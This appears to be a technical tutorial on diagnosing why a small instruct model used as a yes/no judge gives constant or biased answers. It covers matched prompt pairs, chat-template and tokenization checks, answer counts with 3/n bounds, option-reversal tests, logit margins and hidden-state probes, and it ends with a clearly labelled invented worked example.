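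*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured whether models favoured an option because of its position. Asking for an explanation before the choice raised the estimated bias from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3 8B, the estimate went from 0.31 to −1.14, a stronger bias towards the opposite position. Reasoning may have helped Qwen3-0.6B so much because a logic problem has steps to work through, whereas these economic choices depend on preference.

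## How to diagnose the failure in a small instruct model

Anyone with one open-weight model and a consumer graphics card can run the whole diagnosis. A model with 1 billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. The steps below are ordered from least to most demanding, and each ends with a rule for when to stop. Cutoffs such as an AUC of 0.6 are working conventions for a test with about 200 pairs of prompts, not measured boundaries.

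### Step 1: Build matched pairs

The test set should include a right and a wrong version of every claim, with as little difference between the two as possible. A model that always gives the same answer then scores exactly 50%.

Pairs also allow a direct comparison. Dong and colleagues built 1,256 of their 1,880 tool questions so that the same tool helps in one situation and harms in another, such as a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously damp one. A model that ignores the state of the room has the same margin for both questions, while a model that is only biased toward Yes may accept both but with a higher margin for the dry room.

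The edit should not reveal which claim is right, so half of the templates should have words such as "not" in the right claim. About 20 templates with ten pairs each provide enough variety to hold out whole templates later.

If a word-count classifier trained on some templates scores clearly above 50% on the others, the pairs need rewriting before the model is run.

### Step 2: Check the format

Instruct models expect a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* describes two models that share a base model but use different markers, and warns that the wrong markers make performance "drastically worse". Formatting a prompt and then tokenizing it separately can also add special tokens twice. If the tokens that open the reply are missing, the model may continue the user's message, and its scores for YES and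 NO at that point mean little.

Some models write out their reasoning first, so the next token is not an answer at all. Kazei switched this mode off in Qwen3-1.7B.

Software may also cut long prompts to a maximum length and fill short ones with padding tokens. If the padding comes after the prompt, the last position holds padding instead of the end of the question. Yan and colleagues put the padding first, while Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, read the last token that is not padding. Yan and colleagues also had to discard some early results because a formatting setting differed between their probe's training and test prompts. Converting the exact tokens of the shortest and longest prompts back into text and reading them helps catch such faults.

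"YES", "Yes" and "yes" are usually different tokens, and adding a space in front changes the token again. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions whose prompts ended in "Answer:". Scoring the letter together with its leading space, rather than the letter alone, changed accuracy by up to 11% and changed which model ranked first.

The study recommends including the space, but a reply that follows a chat template may begin without one. It is safer to look at the ten highest-scoring tokens on a few prompts and include every form of YES and NO among them. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of such variants for "True" and "False". With the same approach, the margin becomes:

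m = ln(total probability of YES forms) − ln(total probability of NO forms)

Forced choice can misrepresent a model that would have written something else, so it helps to compare its results with the model's written replies. *My Answer is C* (2024) found large mismatches between first-token scores and the text that instruct models wrote. In *Look at the Text* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model got 30.2% of exam questions right by its first-token scores and 50.8% by its written answers. For a Mistral model of the same size, the two figures were within half a percentage point of each other. These are older models, but the check takes little work. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) confirmed that the highest-scoring token was a permitted answer on all 384 of its prompts.

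If a program extracts the answers from written replies, read at least 60 of the replies and compare them with the program's labels.

The format needs fixing before the diagnosis continues if the software has truncated any prompt, or if more than about 2% of the top tokens or replies are not permitted answers.

### Step 3: Count answers by class

Run the prompts with greedy decoding and count YES and NO separately for right and wrong claims. If the model never answers NO, the number of prompts limits how rare NO must be. Suppose its true rate is p. The chance of seeing no NO in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

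p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Prompts without a single NO | Approximate bound, 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 0.25% |

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient has had a side effect. The formula also gives the sample size for a chosen bound. To show with 95% confidence that the NO rate is below 1%, a researcher needs 299 prompts without a NO, which is ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) rounded up.

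The same rule applies to checks on a grader. A second grader agreed with Kazei's grader on all 30 sampled replies, which shows only that the two probably disagree on fewer than 10% of all replies.

The bound for wrong claims depends only on how many wrong claims are tested. Sixty prompts usually include 30, so the model could still reject up to 10% of wrong claims. The formula also assumes that prompts are independent. Repeating a prompt under greedy decoding adds no information, and rewording a question adds less than asking a new one. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions. For prompts built from templates, the equivalent is to resample whole templates.

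The diagnosis can stop here if balanced accuracy is clearly above 50% (by more than about five points with 200 pairs) and neither recall is close to zero. In that case the model has not collapsed, though it may still be biased. If either condition fails, the diagnosis should continue, even if the model gives both answers.

### Step 4: Change the question

Rerun the prompts with the options in reverse order, with the question negated, with other label words and with the content removed.

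Reversing the options shows whether the model is choosing by position or letter rather than by content. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* asked each yes-no question twice, with A standing for Yes and then for No. In one version of its prompts, the model chose the same letter both times in 27 of 32 cases, so its yes-no answer changed. It was right 37 times out of 64. Each of those 27 cases gave exactly one right answer, so the other ten right answers came from the five cases where the yes-no answer stayed the same, and the model was correct in all five.

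This test should use the same reply format as the real task. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) studied models that check answers to questions about videos. Weaker models favoured early options, but the bias was significant only when they gave terse replies, such as a bare letter.

Negating the question helps to show whether the model keeps choosing the word YES or the verdict "it follows". The negated question also needs to be asked with the options in both orders, so that Huang's method can separate bias toward a word from bias toward its position.

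The first test replaces the premises and claim with "N/A" to show the model's default answer. The second restores the claim but leaves out the premises. If the answers still correlate with the labels, the claims alone contain clues to the labels.

If you only need a working judge, you can stop once one version brings balanced accuracy clearly above 50%, and use that version after testing it on new pairs. To explain the original failure, you need to continue.

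### Step 5: Read the logits

One forward pass per prompt gives the YES and NO logits. You can use these to compute the margins, their standard deviation, their AUC and the threshold offset, and to count the pairs in which the right claim has the higher margin.

Rounding can hide small differences between logits. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart. Two logits in that range may therefore round to the same number, and these ties pull the AUC toward 0.5. Redoing the last multiplication, from hidden state to logit, in 32-bit precision removes most of this error.

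*Stopping rule:* the next step depends on the result.

- If the margin is the same on every prompt, return to step 2 and look for padding, cut prompts or the wrong position.
- If the AUC is above about 0.6 and the offset is beyond 2 in either direction, go to step 7. A probe is optional.
- If the AUC is well below 0.5, swap the labels and test again.
- If the AUC is near 0.5, train a probe.

### Step 6: Train a probe

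The diagnosis uses the hidden states from every layer, saved at the end of the claim and at the last prompt token. For 400 prompts and a model with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per state, the states for each position take about 56 megabytes, including those from before the first layer. The rest of the work can run on a CPU.

The next step is to standardise the numbers, compress them and fit a logistic regression. A common rule of thumb is one predictor for every ten cases in the smaller class, so training on 190 right and 190 wrong claims would allow 19 predictors, enough for Kazei's 16. Li, Zhang and colleagues used 50, often with fewer than 100 examples per score, and fitted every transformation inside cross-validation so that test examples could not influence it.

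Even 400 prompts may be too few. Yan and colleagues' probe for a 9-billion-parameter model was right on 73.2% of the invented-category problems after training on 100 examples, and on 92.9% after 2,000. On ProofWriter, the same increase raised accuracy only from 74.8% to 79.9%. A learning curve shows how much a probe's accuracy improves with more training data.

Hold out whole templates, choose the layer using only the training templates, and run the shuffled-label, claim-only and positive controls.

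If a control fails, the probe's score is unreliable until the fault is fixed. The same is true if the margin has a high AUC but a probe on the final layer does not. The margin is a linear score of the final hidden state, so a linear probe with enough data should be able to match it.

### Step 7: Confirm with the predicted repair

It helps to write down the expected result before trying a repair. For a shifted threshold, the best accuracy on balanced data should be about Φ(d′/2), where d′ is the separation between the two classes' margins. For inverted labels, swapping them should turn an AUC of A into 1 − A. If the verdict does not reach the logits, a new threshold should barely help.

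You can accept the diagnosis and stop if the result on held-out templates agrees with the prediction. With 400 prompts, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points, so a difference of more than five points is a reason to recheck the earlier steps.

### From measurements to a diagnosis

Villuri and colleagues distinguish miscalibration (a shifted threshold), misalignment (a verdict that does not reach the logits) and absence (nothing detectable). The table adds the other faults described above. "Chance" means the confidence interval includes 0.5, and "high" means at least 0.6 with an interval that excludes 0.5.

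| Answers | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Reading | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the same | High | High, or not measured | Shifted threshold | Fit a new threshold |
| Constant, or unrelated to correctness | Chance | High, controls passed | Verdict not reaching the logits | Try new label words or read the probe |
| Constant, or mostly wrong | Well below 0.5 | High, or not measured | Inverted label binding | Swap the labels |
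| Constant, or unrelated to correctness | Chance | Chance, positive control passed | Nothing detectable | Add reasoning, or use another model |
| Many unreadable replies or unexpected top tokens | Any | Any | Formatting fault | Return to step 2 |
| Any | Any | High, but also high without the premises or with shuffled labels | Untrustworthy probe | Rewrite the pairs or fix the code |
| Any | High | Chance | Untrustworthy probe | Check its layer, position and training data |
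| Constant | 0.5, because the margin does not vary | Any | Mechanical fault, or a constant output distribution | Return to step 2, since no threshold can help |

A model can fall between two rows. Qwen3-0.6B fits mostly in the first row but also has a small loss at the readout. Yan and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model is closer to the second row on the invented-category problems, where offsets barely helped.

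### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. A model with 1 billion parameters, 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers classifies claims about parcels as right or wrong. The claims come from 20 templates with ten pairs each, which makes 200 right and 200 wrong claims.

A word-count classifier is right on 206 of the 400 prompts from held-out templates, or 51.5%, so the wording reveals little about the answer. The longest prompt has 212 tokens, and the software truncates no prompts. The highest-scoring token is a form of YES or NO on 398 prompts and "The" on the other two, so the format passes.

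Under forced choice, the model answers YES to all 400 prompts. The upper bound on its NO rate is 3/400, or 0.75%, for all prompts and 3/200, or 1.5%, for wrong claims alone. If all prompts from one template tend to get the same answer, there are effectively only 20 observations, one per template. The exact upper bound on the share of templates that produce a NO is then about 14%.

Changing the question gives the following counts.

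| Version | YES or TRUE | NO or FALSE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, YES listed first | 400 | 0 | 50% |
| Original, NO listed first | 400 | 0 | 50% |
| Negated, YES listed first | 360 | 40 | 47% |
| Negated, NO listed first | 336 | 64 | 46% |
| Original, labels TRUE and FALSE | 302 | 98 | 67.5% |

Huang's method separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position in the first four rows. On the original prompts, where YES means "it follows", the model gives that verdict 100% of the time. On the negated prompts, where NO means "it follows", it gives that verdict 10% of the time with YES listed first and 16% with NO listed first. The drops from 100% are therefore 0.90 and 0.84. Half their sum, 0.87, measures the pull toward YES. Half their difference, 0.03, measures the pull toward the first option, so position matters very little here. As with Qwen3-0.6B, a general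 tendency to agree or an overlooked negation could produce a similar pattern.

With TRUE and FALSE, the model accepts 186 of the 200 right claims and 116 of the wrong ones. The answers are now informative, so someone who only needs a judge could stop diagnosing and test this wording on new pairs.

With the labels YES and NO, the YES logit exceeds the NO logit by an average of 3.4 for right claims and 2.6 for wrong claims, both with a standard deviation of 0.6. The smallest margin is 0.9, so the model always answers YES.

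- Class separation: d′ = (3.4 − 2.6)/0.6 = 1.33
- AUC: Φ(1.33/√2) = Φ(0.943) = 0.827
- Average margin: (3.4 + 2.6)/2 = 3.0
- Standard deviation of all the margins: √(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.72
- Threshold offset: 3.0/0.72 = 4.2

The right claim has the higher margin in 182 of the 200 pairs (91%). This is more than the AUC suggests because the two claims in a pair share a subject, which shifts both margins together. A single threshold for all subjects can't adjust for that shift.

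Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error for the AUC. A medical paper, *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, uses it to plan a study of lung injury. For an AUC of A with n₁ right and n₀ wrong claims:

variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) = 0.705 and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) = 0.749. The three terms in the brackets are 0.14, 4.20 and 12.89, and they sum to 17.23. Dividing by 40,000 gives 0.00043, whose square root is 0.021. The 95% interval is therefore 0.827 ± 0.041, or 0.79 to 0.87. Resampling whole templates gives a wider interval of 0.77 to 0.88, still far from chance.

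Removing the premises lowers the margin's AUC to 0.55, so most of the signal depends on the argument rather than on how plausible the claim sounds.

The first row of the decision table already applies, but a probe can show how much more information the hidden states contain. Its AUC on held-out templates is 0.90, compared with 0.51 for shuffled labels and 0.58 for claims without premises. It detects the word "not" perfectly. Training on a quarter, half and all of the data gives AUCs of 0.84, 0.88 and 0.90, so more data might raise the score a little. The probe's AUC is about 0.07 higher than the margin's, which suggests a small loss at the readout in addition to the shifted threshold.

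The predicted accuracy after a threshold repair is Φ(1.33/2), or about 75%. Fitting the threshold on 19 templates and testing it on the remaining one, for each template in turn, gives thresholds between 2.98 and 3.03. The model now accepts 151 right claims and rejects 147 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 298 out of 400, or 74.5%. This is close to the prediction and well above the roughly 45% to 55% obtained by shuffling the new answers among the prompts, so the diagnosis is a shifted threshold.

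### When only text or a few log-probabilities are available

Many commercial services return only text. Steps 1 to 4 still work, apart from the checks on tokens. If a version of the question produces both answers, the counts alone give an estimate of how well the model discriminates. In the invented example with TRUE and FALSE, the hit rate H is 186/200, or 0.93, and the false-alarm rate FA is 116/200, or 0.58. Dong and colleagues give a formula for the criterion c, which measures bias, alongside the one for d′:

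d′ = z(H) − z(FA) = 1.48 − 0.20 = 1.27

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)] = −0.84

The negative criterion means the model is biased toward answering TRUE. The separation corresponds to an AUC of about 0.82, almost the same as the AUC of the YES/NO margins. Neither formula works on the original wording, because both rates are 100% there and z is infinite.

Sampling several replies to each prompt can get around this. If the invented model produced only YES and NO, then at temperature 1, the standard sampling setting, it would answer NO to about 3.8% of right claims and 7.9% of wrong ones. Five replies to each prompt would give about 38 NO answers in 1,000 replies for right claims and 79 in 1,000 for wrong ones, a difference too large to be due to chance. Raising the temperature to 2 halves every margin and makes NO more common, but it also makes stray words more likely.

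If a model doesn't give one of the permitted answers, it can state its decision in its own words and a second model can classify the reply. Huang tested this with two families of judge models, which agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored.

Some services also return log-probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens. When both YES and NO are listed, the margin is the difference between their log-probabilities, so step 5 works as usual. When NO is missing, the list gives only a lower limit on the margin. If YES has a log-probability of −0.05 and the last listed token has −5.80, the margin over any single unlisted form of NO is at least 5.75. Prompts with only a lower limit can't be ranked reliably, so if there are many, a different pair of labels may work better.

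Without access to the hidden states, a researcher cannot distinguish a verdict that fails to reach the logits from one that the model never computed. If the margin's AUC is at chance, the researcher should report that the outputs contain no detectable verdict and make no claim about the model's internal state.

### Common wrong conclusions

A model that scores 50% may still be able to do the task. The invented model scored 50% while giving the right claim the higher margin in 91% of pairs.

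**"It never answers NO."** A test that produces no NO answers does not prove that the model never gives one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, makes the same point about treatments with no recorded side effects. The 3/n rule gives an approximate upper limit on how common an unseen event could still be, where n is the number of cases observed.

**"The answers are balanced now, so the repair worked."** Balanced answers can still be random, so check their accuracy on held-out prompts.

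If the model says YES to everything, Step 4 may show that it is biased toward a word or a position rather than trying to please the user.

To conclude from a failed probe that the information is absent, a researcher needs at least a positive control, a learning curve and a search across layers and positions. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the kinds of probe they tried.

The diagnosis applies to one prompt format and one pair of labels, so it doesn't show that the model is broken in general. Changing either the format or the labels means repeating at least steps 2 to 5.
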